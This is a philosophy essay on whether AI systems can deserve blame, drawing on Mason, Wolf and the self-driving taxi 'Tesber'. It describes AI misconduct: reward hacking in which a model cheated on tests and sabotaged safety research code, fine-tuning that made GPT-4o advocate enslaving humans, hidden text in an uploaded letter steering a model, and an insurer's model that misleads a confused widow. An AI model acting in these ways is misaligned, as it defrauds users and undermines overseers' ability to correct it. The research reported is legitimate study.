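An AI system that is unfit for ordinary blame may also be unfit for detached blame, which fits only an agent with a bad attitude of its own. Suppose the insurer's model fails every test for ordinary blame. It cannot improve its verdicts by reconsidering them, and it apologises as readily for things it never did as for things it did. These failures would not be enough to justify blaming it in the detached way, as we blame JoJo, because a flood or a virus would fail the same tests and it makes no sense to condemn either.

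### Agents and their attitudes

The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), compares AI systems with companies, courts and states, which also pursue goals without being human. He counts something as an agent, in a minimal sense, if it has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to bring about what it wants, in line with what it believes.

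A virus spreads efficiently, but it doesn't meet all three conditions because it has no representation of the people it infects. A robotic floor cleaner arguably does meet them, since it has a map of the flat, has a goal and can move around. The insurer's model seems to meet them too, since its working notes represent the widow as confused, it steers conversations towards renewals, and its messages affect what she does.

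Minimal agency is not enough for blame. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, assume that many existing AI systems are minimal agents. But toddlers and many animals are minimal agents too, and the paper treats it as at least an open question whether we can blame them. For example, a floor cleaner that swallows an earring has a goal, but no attitude towards the earring's owner.

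Mason also requires that a bad attitude be connected to the agent's evaluative judgements, which rules out hypnotic suggestions and stray impulses. Similar behaviour in a language model isn't good evidence of what the model values. If a customer uploads a letter with hidden text telling the model to mislead the next caller, the text can act as something like a hypnotic suggestion. Language models also usually choose their words partly by chance, so one reply in a thousand may be bizarre, something like a stray impulse.

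But the agent need not be aware of the attitude. Mason counts Robert Harris's homicidal tendencies as his own even if he could give no reasons for them. She excludes only features for which nobody could have reasons even in principle, such as height and eye colour. So a model could have a bad attitude that it never mentions and would deny if we asked.

### Travis and the automated taxi

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some AI systems have a bad will. They begin with Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. He follows the traffic rules when someone might catch him breaking them. One night, in a long narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the road. He can't drive round him, and stopping or turning back would take a lot of time. It is dark, nobody else is around, and the passengers are deep in conversation. Travis runs the man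 over.

Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also to maximise profit. It has learned that breaking the rules can increase profit when nobody is watching. In the same lane, it detects the man, registers that its passengers are not looking, infers that the most efficient option is to run him over, and does so.

The argument then goes as follows.

1. Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to moral considerations and acts accordingly.
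2. To care about something is to have an intrinsic desire for it, that is, to want it for its own sake. To be indifferent to it is to lack that desire.
3. So an agent is blameworthy for an act if what explains the act is an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or the lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good.
4. AI systems like Tesber can have intrinsic desires.
5. Tesber wants profit and has no desire to avoid killing people.
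6. The lack of that desire explains why it ran the man over.
7. So Tesber is blameworthy for running him over.

Steps 2 and 3 come from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. On their account, an agent with good will wants things that are in fact right or good, but need not think of them as right or good. If utilitarianism is true, someone who wants to maximise happiness wants everything that is right. Someone who wants to relieve suffering, tell the truth or avoid killing wants part of what is right. This is how Huckleberry Finn can show good will while believing he is doing wrong.

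For step 4, Altehenger and colleagues go through the main theories of desire. On the standard functionalist theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. Tesber is disposed in this way towards profit for its own sake. Its inability to put beliefs into words does not show that it has none, since by that standard infants, most animals and people with severe aphasia would have no beliefs, and so no desires, either. On a related theory, a desire is a state whose function is to cause certain behaviour, and a designer can give a state its function just as evolution can.

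Arpaly and Schroeder themselves hold a reward theory of desire, on which someone intrinsically desires whatever their learning system treats as a reward. For example, Louis is dancing with Ella, and when he steps back at the right moment, she smiles. Her smile strengthens the link in his brain between what he saw and what he did. Because his learning system treats smiles as rewards, he intrinsically desires that people smile at him. Many AI systems learn from rewards in a similar way, and we can suppose that Tesber's learning system treats profit as a reward.

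The remaining theory holds that to desire something is to be disposed to have certain feelings about it, such as pleasure on learning that it has happened. Altehenger and colleagues reply that nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so we cannot rule out that an AI system has feelings. That is true, but it gives us no reason to think Tesber has them. Anyone who accepts this theory can reasonably stop at step 4.

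Step 6 needs care because Tesber lacks countless things that would have saved the man. Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of a failed harvest. The crops failed because the rains did not come, but it would be silly to say that they failed because aliens did not bring eternal life to every creature on Earth, even though that would also have saved the crops. Rain comes in nearby possible worlds, meaning situations only slightly different from ours, and the aliens do not. Altehenger and colleagues likewise require the missing desire to make a difference in nearby worlds. A programmer could easily have given Tesber a desire to avoid killing people, or Tesber could have learned one, and it would then presumably have stopped.

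### How far the argument succeeds

One objection is that the argument would make too many things blameworthy, since dogs and toddlers also lack a desire to avoid killing people. Altehenger and colleagues answer that biology keeps dogs and toddlers from acquiring that desire in any nearby possible world, so its absence does not explain what they do.

This reply makes blame depend on the wrong thing. Two taxis might have the same goal and each run a man over for the same reason. An engineer could have changed the first with one line of code, but nobody could have changed the second, an older design, without rebuilding it. It would be odd to disapprove only of the first. The ease of changing the first taxi seems a better reason to blame the engineer than to blame the taxi, and Altehenger and colleagues leave open whether designers are blameworthy too.

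They add that it would not be so bad if toddlers were blameworthy in their sense, because that sense is mild. But a sense mild enough to fit a two-year-old who bites his sister leaves out much of what we think about Travis.

A better explanation is that the toddler does not understand what he is doing to his sister. He can't be indifferent to an injury if he has no idea what an injury is. The same explanation casts some doubt on whether Tesber is ruthless. A morally ignorant agent still knows the non-moral facts, including that the man will die. If Tesber represents him only as an object of a certain shape that is expensive to hit in front of witnesses, its mistake is closer to ignorance of fact, and it is dangerous but not ruthless. In the story, Tesber detects "a man", but we aren't told how much it understands about men. A language model is more likely to have the understanding that ruthlessness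 requires, because it can usually work out what someone's death would mean to him and his family.

Many people will find the conclusion absurd whatever the argument for it. Altehenger and colleagues answer, first, that if it is absurd, there must be a flaw in either the desire account of blame or the leading theories of desire, which would be worth knowing. This is fair, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide what to think of Tesber. Their second answer is more useful. They claim only that it can be fitting to judge Tesber ruthless and to disapprove of what it did, not that Tesber deserves punishment.

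They also reply to Hakli and Mäkelä, who compare a robot's engineered goals to those of a manipulated human. They say a ruthless act is ruthless no matter where the ruthlessness came from. They reject Véliz's view that a will requires sentience, though only in a note.

The argument is strongest as a challenge to anyone who condemns Travis but excuses Tesber to name the difference that matters. It isn't enough to say that Tesber is missing a safety feature, because a car without airbags is missing one too, and that car doesn't register the passenger, check for witnesses and drive on, as Tesber does. It would be a real difference if Tesber felt nothing or didn't understand death, though engineers could give it an understanding of death.

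### Disapproval without anger

Altehenger and colleagues call their response "attributability blame". It combines a negative moral evaluation of an agent with disapproval, without anger, resentment or indignation. In an example they adapt from Miranda Fricker, two people discussing a coming strike in France each blame someone without needing to get angry. One thinks the lorry drivers are at fault for being greedy, and the other thinks the management is at fault for being stingy.

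Attributability blame is close to the mildest form of Mason's detached blame. Both respond to a bad will, and neither needs an answer from the agent blamed. In her 2015 paper, Mason says that we "disapprove, despise, disavow", and attributability blame involves only the disapproval. But detached blame can be fierce. Mason also thinks an agent's history can weaken detached blame, whereas Altehenger and colleagues, like Watson and Scanlon, think history doesn't affect attributability.

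Disapproval has to involve more than a negative judgement, or the cousin who thinks JoJo cruel and goes on dining with him would count as disapproving. Refusing to ride in Tesber isn't enough either, since we would also refuse to ride in a taxi with bad brakes, though for a different reason. Bad brakes may fail at any time, whereas Tesber will run people over precisely when it expects to get away with it, and someone who avoids it for that reason is responding to its will.

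Tollon would reject even this, because he thinks the objective attitude is appropriate towards such systems in the attributability sense too. Someone who agrees with him would still take Tesber off the road, and would call it unsafe but never ruthless. If Tesber understands what it is doing to the man, "unsafe" seems to leave something out. It would also be hard to explain why contempt could fit Travis but not Tesber. Altehenger and colleagues don't claim that contempt could fit Tesber, but their argument doesn't rule it out.

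Their view also differs from Mason's. They based it on desires because they did not want to claim that AI systems can have emotions or make normative judgements, whereas Mason requires a link to the agent's evaluative judgements. Tesber, which ranks routes by profit and may evaluate nothing else, could therefore meet their condition but not Mason's.

A language model produces evaluations on any subject, but nobody has stipulated what it wants. On the reward theory, it may want nothing once it is in use, because it has usually stopped learning from rewards by then. On the functionalist theory, it still has desires if it reliably works towards certain outcomes, and whether it does is partly an empirical question.

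### Whether language models have stable attitudes

The best-known evidence that they do comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They asked in both orders and repeated the questions, then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance of choosing x over y is

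P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x scores one point higher than y and each has a variance of one half, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

These scores fitted larger models' preferences better than smaller models'. The largest models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. These appeared in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes, compared with a quarter if a model chose at random. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

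Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly. Mason's condition allows for unacknowledged attitudes like this.

But these models were choosing between options with no task to do. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep the same preferences while working on a task. They had five models make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script, and also with no task. They collected more than 1.2 million choices across two experiments.

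In the experiment with 50 outcomes, the overall order hardly changed between contexts. The average correlation between the rankings in two contexts was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay. It did so for two regions in the video blog and for none in the other three contexts.

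The models were less erratic than the 60.8% suggests, because each outcome had ten pairs of contexts in which its ranking could change. For a single outcome and a single pair of contexts, Trhlik and colleagues found a significant change in 21.9% of cases. In the other experiment, which asked models to compare countries, context made a significant difference to one Llama model's choices in 22 of 60 tests, but rewording the question did so in only 3 of 30, so the changes were not just noise. Rankings of world events such as nuclear war were the most stable, while those concerning human lives, animals and the model's own survival changed much more.

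*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) cites several studies in which small changes to a prompt altered the cultural values that models seemed to express. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) also found that results depended on how the question was formatted, though less so in larger models. More importantly for blame, the values it measured correlated only weakly with the actions models preferred. GPT-4-turbo wrote the example actions, and nobody checked all of them, but the result is still a reason not to condemn a model for its answers to a questionnaire.

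*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It compares some 150,000 model responses with data from human surveys, and reports that advanced models have a "crystallized value core" even though their answers swing when someone repeats the question. It concludes that a model's values are a distribution rather than a fixed point. People's attitudes are similar. A man who snaps at his children on four evenings out of five is a bad-tempered father, even though we can't be sure how he will behave tonight.

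A system that behaves differently in different contexts may still have an attitude. A manager may be gentle at church but consistently cruel at the office, and we rightly blame him for the cruelty. A school essay is a harder case, because a student may argue for a view she does not hold. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a model's preferences changed or only its idea of what the user expected.

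The evidence therefore supports attributing some broad priorities to language models, such as valuing a saved life above a sum of money. It gives much less support to the claim that they trade one person's good against another's at a fixed rate. Accusations of disregard are usually about such trade-offs rather than broad priorities. In the insurer's case, we want to know how much weight the model gives to a confused widow's savings when it has policies to sell, and we can only find out by testing it in that job.

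### Telling disregard from malfunction

A system can show disregard whether or not it is working as its makers intended. Tesber may work exactly as designed, while a mistake in training might leave another model indifferent to its customers, which its makers would call a malfunction. A judge does need to rule out failures in which the system's goals had little to do with the harm it did.

The judge should first check that the system had the facts. If Tesber's camera misidentified the man as a plastic bag, Tesber's goals may have been decent. The insurer's model recorded that the widow was confused and the policy useless to her, but that note is good evidence only if it affected what the model did. To test this, the judge can give the model customers who differ only in whether they are confused or alert. If it misleads both groups equally often, it may just be wrong about the policy, but if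 it misleads mainly the confused customers, it is using their confusion, much as Tesber uses the dark.

It also helps to vary how much profit the insurer gives up if the model treats the widow well. Suppose the model could also offer her an equally profitable policy that would pay out. If it reliably offers her that policy, it gives her interests some weight, though not enough. If it seems to choose between the two policies at random, it looks indifferent to her. If it sells her the useless policy even when the other would earn the insurer more, that begins to look like ill will, which Altehenger and colleagues illustrate with a combat drone that wants only to kill people.

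Next, the judge should check whether the behaviour comes from the model's instructions. A secret command to deceive confused customers would be like the hypnotist's suggestion, and if the deception stops when we delete the command, we have little reason to attribute it to the model's own values. But an ordinary sales target includes no instruction to deceive, so if a model cheats widows to meet one, the disregard for them is its own, as it would be for a human salesman.

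Finally, the behaviour has to recur. The judge should repeat the widow's case many times, rewording her letters and changing details that ought not to matter, while keeping the model in the same job. If the model misleads her in nearly every version, the fault is unlikely to be a stray output. The insurer would still have something to fix if it misled her once in a thousand runs, but there would probably be no attitude to condemn. Even a consistent result supports only a narrow accusation, for example that the system disregards confused customers when selling insurance, because it might treat the same widow with great care when helping with her tax return.

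## Whether upbringing or training weakens the blame

Suppose the insurer's model does disregard confused customers. The insurer might reply that the model can't help it, because training made it what it is. People say the same about Robert Harris and his childhood. In her 2015 paper, Mason argues that facts like these don't affect ordinary blame but can weaken detached blame, in which we condemn someone without expecting an answer. If she is right, detached blame might not apply to AI systems at all, because everything about their characters comes from training.

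### Mason's pairs

Mason imagines learning that Tony Blair was a sad and lonely child who longed for an older brother to admire. This might explain some of what he did as prime minister, but it would not make him less blameworthy, because he understood at some level that he was doing wrong. When we blame someone in the ordinary way, we set aside how he came to be who he is. Mason thinks we are right to do this, because someone who can judge his own acts correctly has not suffered moral damage.

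A woman whose parents beat her, and who now hits her own son while knowing that it is wrong, is a harder example than someone with a lonely childhood, because her upbringing does seem to lessen her blame. Mason can say that it does so only because it makes the woman's temper harder to control now. Mason's later theory already makes allowances for present difficulties such as depression. A woman with an equally bad temper and a happy childhood would then deserve the same allowance.

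In discussing detached blame, Mason compares people who have the same faults but acquired them differently. She contrasts the real Harris with what Gary Watson called a "bad apple", a man just like Harris but without the terrible childhood. Harris seems evil however he got that way, but next to the bad apple, who seems "really evil", he looks more like a product of his environment.

She draws a similar contrast between JoJo and his father, Jo. Jo had an ordinary moral education, so nothing softens our condemnation of him. JoJo does what Jo did, but growing up at Jo's court made him that way.

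The third pair concerns Kleinbart, who does not love his wife. Suppose she discovers that a poison he has been taking in for years wore away his love. Mason expects her dislike to turn into something closer to pity.

According to Mason, when we learn how badly something damaged a person, we begin to see him as acted upon more than acting, and we move towards Strawson's objective attitude. She does not call this an excuse, because an excuse would restore our good opinion of him, while this distances us further from him. She would have a court ignore it, so it changes little in practice.

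Harris was certainly more acted upon than acting when he was six. It is less obvious that this was still true when he killed two people, or that it is true of JoJo, who runs a country. Mason has to answer that the damage persists in the adult and limits what he can respond to.

### Damage and ordinary history

Everyone has a history, so having one can't by itself weaken blame. Mason's rough view is that some histories damage the agent, emotionally, epistemically or in some other psychological way. Harris's damage is emotional, and Mason stipulates that he would probably have been normal if he had had a normal upbringing. JoJo's damage may be epistemic, because he trusts his father's circle too much. Mason leaves a full defence of the distinction between damaging histories and others for another occasion.

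The distinction becomes strained when Mason applies it to the American father of 1952 who educates his sons but not his daughters. She calls him a product of his time, and therefore less of an agent, because most people shared his beliefs. But his upbringing was ordinary for its day. If an ordinary upbringing can count as damage whenever later generations reject what it taught, then probably everyone has been damaged by their upbringing.

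Mason is less lenient in *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance*, a later chapter she wrote with Alan Wilson. They argue that ignorance can be culpable even when nearly everyone shares it, if it comes from vices such as arrogance, which serves a person's self-importance, or laziness, which serves his comfort. A father who never asked what his daughters wanted because the answer might have been expensive is lazy in this sense, and his neighbours' laziness doesn't excuse him.

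Mason thinks moral outliers, such as the oil executive, deserve detached blame in full because nothing in their backgrounds explains their badness. But she agrees with Watson that if nothing went wrong in such a person's upbringing, something must have gone wrong in his genes or brain. She concedes that our blame remains at full strength only "so long as the badness remains unexplained", and that it would weaken, just as it does for Harris, if we discovered a genetic mutation or a reaction to some protein that made the outliers what they are.

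It is less clear how much of this view Mason keeps in *Ways to be Blameworthy*. Björnsson and Bykvist summarise the book chapter by chapter, including its treatment of detached blame and of exemptions, and do not mention upbringing as something that weakens detached blame. They also report that detached blame is no longer essentially about the quality of a person's will. That leaves less reason for history to weaken it, since a cruel act is equally cruel whatever made the agent cruel. In her 2024 replies, Mason still allows detached blame for people like JoJo, which is compatible with the 2015 view that he deserves less of it than Jo. The claim that history weakens detached blame is therefore best attributed to the 2015 paper rather than treated as a settled part of her theory.

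### Watson, Scanlon and Wolf

Watson finds it puzzling that a terrible childhood should matter at all, since it explains why Harris is cruel but does not show that he isn't. Mason reports that Watson solved this by distinguishing attributability, which a bad past does not affect, from accountability, which it can reduce. On this view, a Harris with a terrible childhood and a Harris without one are equally vicious, but the first may be less accountable.

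Scanlon argues that the past could matter to sanctions because nobody could reasonably be expected to accept rules that ignored whether someone had an adequate opportunity to avoid becoming what he is. The real Harris had no such opportunity, but the bad apple presumably did. Scanlon relies on bad conditions for choosing, rather than the mere fact that our acts have causes, because he does not want to imply that nobody is ever responsible for anything.

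Mason replies that the fairness of a sanction often depends on what it will achieve. She suggests that a teacher who lowers his standards for children from deprived backgrounds may do them more harm than one who keeps the same standards and works harder to help them succeed. Someone whose wickedness has an obvious cause, such as extreme poverty, may also be a better candidate for rehabilitation than someone whose wickedness nobody can explain. We can't infer from either point how far Harris is to blame. Mason suspects that if we set aside what a sanction will achieve, a bad childhood does not affect whether someone should be sanctioned.

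That may be too hasty, because many people think a judge should consider a defendant's childhood even if it doesn't affect whether he will reoffend. But Mason is right that this would not explain the reaction to Kleinbart. His wife isn't deciding on a sanction, yet learning about the poison still changes what she feels.

Watson later stopped appealing to history and, like Scanlon, relied on the wrongdoer's lack of moral capacity. But the real Harris and the bad apple lack the same capacities, so if only capacity matters, they should get equal leniency.

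Susan Wolf, who invented JoJo, goes further than either of them. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (Faraci and Shoemaker 2010) sets out her argument. JoJo does what he wants, and on reflection he wholeheartedly wants to be the sort of person he is. Many philosophers had held that this is enough for responsibility, because his acts express his deepest self. Wolf adds that the deepest self must be sane, meaning able to know right from wrong and to appreciate the world for what it is. JoJo could not help having mistaken values, so she thinks it "dubious at best" that he is responsible. She says the same about whether slaveholders, Nazis and male chauvinists are fully responsible.

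Wolf excuses JoJo because he is insane, not because he had no control over his upbringing. None of us controlled ours, and we could no more avoid being sane than he could avoid being insane. Mason rejects this symmetry because she thinks JoJo's upbringing damaged him, whereas ours merely formed us. But her view is closer to Wolf's than this suggests, since she also needs some standard of healthy moral development to call JoJo damaged.

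Faraci and Shoemaker object that not knowing something is different from being unable to know it. JoJo has never grasped that it is wrong to express ill will towards peasants, but it doesn't follow that he couldn't. Perhaps he was only badly isolated. This objection supports Mason's claim that an extensive education could bring JoJo into the moral community. If he can learn, "insane" is probably the wrong word for him.

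The philosopher Craig Agule explains our mixed feelings differently. He thinks both blame and sympathy fit a wrongdoer who has suffered terribly, and that the two conflict in several ways. On his view, such cases raise the question of whether and how to blame the wrongdoer, but are little help in deciding whether he is responsible. Kleinbart's wife might find it hard to despise a man she has just begun to pity, even if he is as contemptible as before. Mason's pairs don't rule out this explanation, because they show only that blame weakens when sympathy begins.

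### What people say about JoJo and Tom

Mason and Wolf both rely on our intuitions about JoJo. Faraci and Shoemaker had noticed that their students needed a lot of coaching before they agreed with Wolf that he is not responsible. In their 2010 study, they asked students at Bowling Green State University to rate how blameworthy he is for sending people to prison, death or torture, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Each student read one of three versions of the story, with 30 students per version. The first didn't mention his upbringing. The second followed Wolf's story and added that the country was entirely cut off. In the third, JoJo also spends a year abroad at 21 and sees leaders who treat their subjects with respect.

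In their later work on Huck and JoJo, Faraci and Shoemaker used a more familiar setting. Tom, a 25-year-old white man, is a proud racist who believes he is morally obligated to humiliate people who are not white. In some versions, he grew up in New Orleans learning to respect everyone equally and became a racist as an adult. In others, he learned his racism as a child on an isolated island in the Louisiana bayous. He moves to another town, where he sees a black man who has tripped and fallen, and either spits on the man or, against his own moral beliefs, helps him up. Between 83 and 85 people read each version.

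| Character and act | Upbringing in the story | Mean rating, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| JoJo tortures | None described | Blame 5.80 |
| JoJo tortures | Isolated, with his father as model | Blame 4.77 |
| JoJo tortures | The same, then a year abroad | Blame 4.93 |
| Tom spits | Learned equal respect | Blame 6.68 |
| Tom spits | Learned racism in isolation | Blame 5.40 |
| Tom helps | Learned equal respect | Praise 4.28 |
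| Tom helps | Learned racism in isolation | Praise 5.40 |

These results fit Mason's view better than Wolf's. JoJo's upbringing lowered his rating by about one point. Nobody who read Wolf's version thought him entirely blameless, and the most common rating was 6. Tom's upbringing made a similar difference. People evidently think a bad upbringing reduces blame without removing it, as Mason says of detached blame.

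The year abroad barely changed how much people blamed JoJo. Faraci and Shoemaker had expected people to blame him more once he had seen a better way to rule. They explain that exposure alone wouldn't correct his ignorance, because he doesn't know that ill will is wrong. Mason could add that we would expect this if his judgement were damaged. But with 30 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and Faraci and Shoemaker suspect that it may have.

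The praise ratings are harder for Mason to explain. People gave Tom more credit for helping if he had grown up among racists, but if a bad upbringing makes someone less of an agent, we might expect it to reduce praise as well as blame. Faraci and Shoemaker propose that both depend on how difficult it was for him to see the right thing to do. They compare him to someone whose teachers have always told him that the duck-rabbit drawing is a duck. We don't think much worse of him if he misses the rabbit, and we are impressed if he finds it. Mason could reply that Tom goes against his upbringing when he helps, so the act seems especially his own. This is reasonable, but difficulty explains both the blame and the praise ratings without any claim about how much of an agent Tom is.

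In *Good Selves, True Selves*, Faraci and Shoemaker found some support for Mason's explanation after all. They gave the same four stories to 307 people online and also asked whether what Tom did expressed his true self, "the person he really is deep down inside". People thought the spitting expressed less of his true self if he had learned racism as a child, and this judgement helped to explain why they blamed him less. This result is close to Mason's idea that we come to doubt whether Harris is the author of his acts. It also counts somewhat against Agule's suggestion, because pity alone need not change anyone's opinion of who Tom really is.

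Faraci and Shoemaker now suggest that we give people the benefit of the doubt when we can easily find an outside explanation for their bad conduct, and that an onlooker loses nothing by doing so. If the participants had imagined themselves as the man on the ground, the difference between the two Toms might have disappeared.

These findings belong to a wider dispute about why we blame such people less, which Daigle and Demaree-Cotton describe in *Blame Mitigation*. Some philosophers think we do so because these people are less able to recognise and follow moral reasons, and others because their acts reflect less of their deep selves. Mason's explanation resembles the second view, since she says that a lack of moral capacity makes no difference to detached blame.

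None of these studies separated ordinary from detached blame. A participant who rated Tom at 5 might have wanted an apology from him or might have written him off. So the studies show that upbringing reduces blame of some kind, but they can't show that it reduces only the detached kind, or that it should.

### If training explains everything

A defender of the insurer's model could use Mason's 2015 claims as follows.

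1. Detached blame weakens when we learn that something outside an agent's control made it bad.
2. Training gives an AI system its whole character, and no system chooses its training.
3. So detached blame weakens for every AI system with a bad will, and if we knew enough about the training, only the objective attitude would be left.

The same argument could excuse people, since nobody chooses their genes or parents. It seems more compelling for AI systems because we know who trained them and roughly how, and because a developer can change a model's behaviour by changing its training, whereas JoJo's father could not repeat JoJo's childhood with one lesson removed.

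The best reply is that we can explain someone's character without showing that anything damaged them. A generous woman's character also has causes, perhaps a generous grandmother, and learning about them doesn't make her less generous or less of an agent. Mason relies on this distinction when she says that we all have histories but only some are damaging. By that distinction, step 1 is too broad and should say that detached blame weakens when we learn that something damaged the agent.

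Her concession about the gene or protein makes this reply harder for her to give. She says that blame is at full strength while badness remains unexplained, which suggests that any explanation would weaken it. This may be a fair description of how we feel, but it can't be right about blameworthiness. If a laboratory discovered the oil executive's mutation tomorrow, he would have had it all along, so the discovery couldn't change how much condemnation he deserves.

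The same idea gives absurd results when applied to AI systems. Models would be less blameworthy if their developer kept careful training records than if it lost those records. Models would also gradually become innocent as researchers came to understand their inner workings.

Mason would do better to say that the mutation matters only if it damaged something. A mutation that left the executive unable to care about anyone would be like Kleinbart's poison. But if his genes only made him ambitious and fond of money, as many decent people are, they would explain a good deal about him without excusing anything he did. Some outliers would then remain fully blameworthy even after we had explained them completely.

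Excusing agents because their upbringing or training damaged them requires a standard for damage other than badness itself, or every bad agent would count as damaged. For people, the standard could be what a tolerable childhood usually produces, but AI systems have no usual childhood. We could instead ask whether a system turned out as its developer intended. But then a self-driving taxi designed to run people over for profit would count as undamaged, and its ruthlessness would be more excusable if it resulted from a programming error. Whether the ruthlessness was intended seems to be a fact about the engineers rather than the taxi.

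Another way to tell whether a system is damaged is to ask whether it used to be better. This works for Kleinbart, who once loved his wife. But Mason thinks JoJo is damaged too, even though he was never any better.

The most promising standard is whether the upbringing or training impaired the agent's abilities. JoJo's upbringing impaired his ability to weigh evidence, which presumably also makes him a poor judge of foreign ambassadors. We can look for similar impairments in an AI system by comparing it with a version that shared its earlier training but not the suspect part. If the insurer's model can no longer detect customers' confusion, even when doing so would increase sales, its training has damaged it. If it still detects confusion and uses that information, its training has given it a goal but left the relevant abilities intact, and this does not weaken the blame.

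### Emergent misalignment and the poisoned Kleinbart

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to worsen a language model's character that looks much like poisoning. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training, known as fine-tuning, on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user made an ordinary request for help and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples concerned ethics or people. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AIs should enslave humans and dangerous advice to a user who was bored. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates as high as 50% in some models.

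Later work found that the effect does not depend on code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Nearly all of the resulting answers were coherent, and up to 40% were misaligned. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

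The model closely resembles Kleinbart in some respects. Both had better attitudes before someone or something else changed them. Nothing the model learned gave it a reason for its new attitudes, either, since a flaw in a database query doesn't justify enslaving anyone. JoJo, by contrast, adopted the values his father taught him.

However, unlike the effect of a poison, the effect of this training depended on how the model understood it. Betley and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same insecure code, but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, and the model did not become malicious. The harm seems to have come from practising a kind of betrayal, in which the model gave insecure code to a trusting user without telling him.

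Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a similar result. A model that learned to cheat on programming tests during training also misbehaved in other ways, and in one evaluation it tried to sabotage safety research code 12% of the time. When the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. In this respect the fine-tuning is more like a bad upbringing than a poison, because its wider effects depended on how the cheating was presented. A boy whose employer makes him cheat customers may conclude that he is a crook and start behaving like one elsewhere, whereas a boy who bluffs at cards usually does not.

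The change is also easy to undo. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers restored good behaviour by training the models further on a few hundred harmless examples. They also identified a pattern of internal activity that was strongly active on text quoting morally questionable characters, and associated it with a "toxic persona". The models became more misaligned when the researchers strengthened this pattern and less misaligned when they weakened it. On Mason's 2015 account, finding such a pattern would be like finding the outlier's gene. But every attitude a model has, good or bad, must correspond to some pattern inside it, so the discovery alone shouldn't weaken the blame.

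The quick recovery suggests a comparison with someone who is drunk or drugged and "not himself", whom Strawson would exempt only temporarily. But it is unclear which character is the model's own. We pity the poisoned Kleinbart because we assume the loving husband was the real one. GPT-4o's helpfulness also came from training, applied to a model that had learned from both kind and cruel writing. If a few thousand examples can make it malicious and a few hundred can make it pleasant again, perhaps neither character is a deep part of the model. In that case, however the fine-tuned model's malice arose, it is a poor target for detached blame because it may hardly be the model's own.

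If the malice persists across the contexts that matter, the abilities standard gives a more mixed answer than the comparison with poison. The fine-tuned model can still write fluently about what would hurt someone, and it often uses this knowledge to give harmful advice. It has apparently lost its disposition to care but kept most of its understanding. Kleinbart also kept his understanding, and Mason thinks losing his love was damage enough. So she should say that blame weakens here too, provided the model's earlier disposition was stable enough to count as something it had and lost.

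Whether training weakens detached blame for the insurer's model depends on how the model came to disregard confused customers. Suppose the insurer fine-tuned a considerate model to fill in forms carelessly, and it unexpectedly began exploiting widows. Detached blame would then weaken considerably, as it does for Kleinbart. If the insurer instead trained it on thousands of calls in which successful salesmen misled confused customers, the model would be more like JoJo, who learned cruelty by watching an expert. How much the blame weakened would depend on whether those calls had also narrowed what the model could notice or consider. But if the model went through the same training as its considerate competitors, kept all its abilities and still came to treat confusion as a sales opportunity, it would be in Jo's position, and we would have no reason to condemn it less even if we had a complete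 record of its training.

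## Whether to express the blame, and to whom

Even if the insurer's model fully deserved detached blame, it would not follow that anyone should express it. Brink and Nelkin (2024) point out that blaming a blameworthy person can be inappropriate, either because it would backfire or because the person doing the blaming has committed the same fault. A sales director who rewarded the model for every renewal and never asked how it got them is badly placed to condemn it for exploiting a widow. The widow's son does not share that fault, but he still has to decide what to do about his anger. He can address the model, condemn it to other people, change how his family deals with it, or say nothing.

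### Confronting, condemning, withdrawing and keeping quiet

In *What's the Point of Blame* (2017), Miranda Fricker compares addressing blame to someone with warning them. You haven't fully warned a friend that her hot chocolate will burn her tongue if she thinks you are quoting a film. Similarly, a reproach succeeds only if the wrongdoer recognises it as one. Its aim is to make them feel remorse. Suppose your neighbours promised to walk your dog while you were away and didn't. If they are sorry only because you now refuse to water their plants, they have missed the point of your reproach.

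Fricker accepts that reproaches sometimes make people more stubborn. She suggests that in those cases it may work better to drop the accusation and say how the conduct affected you. This might be the best way to approach Aunt Bertha, who storms out when anyone calls her unkind but might listen to how the couple next door felt when she ignored them.

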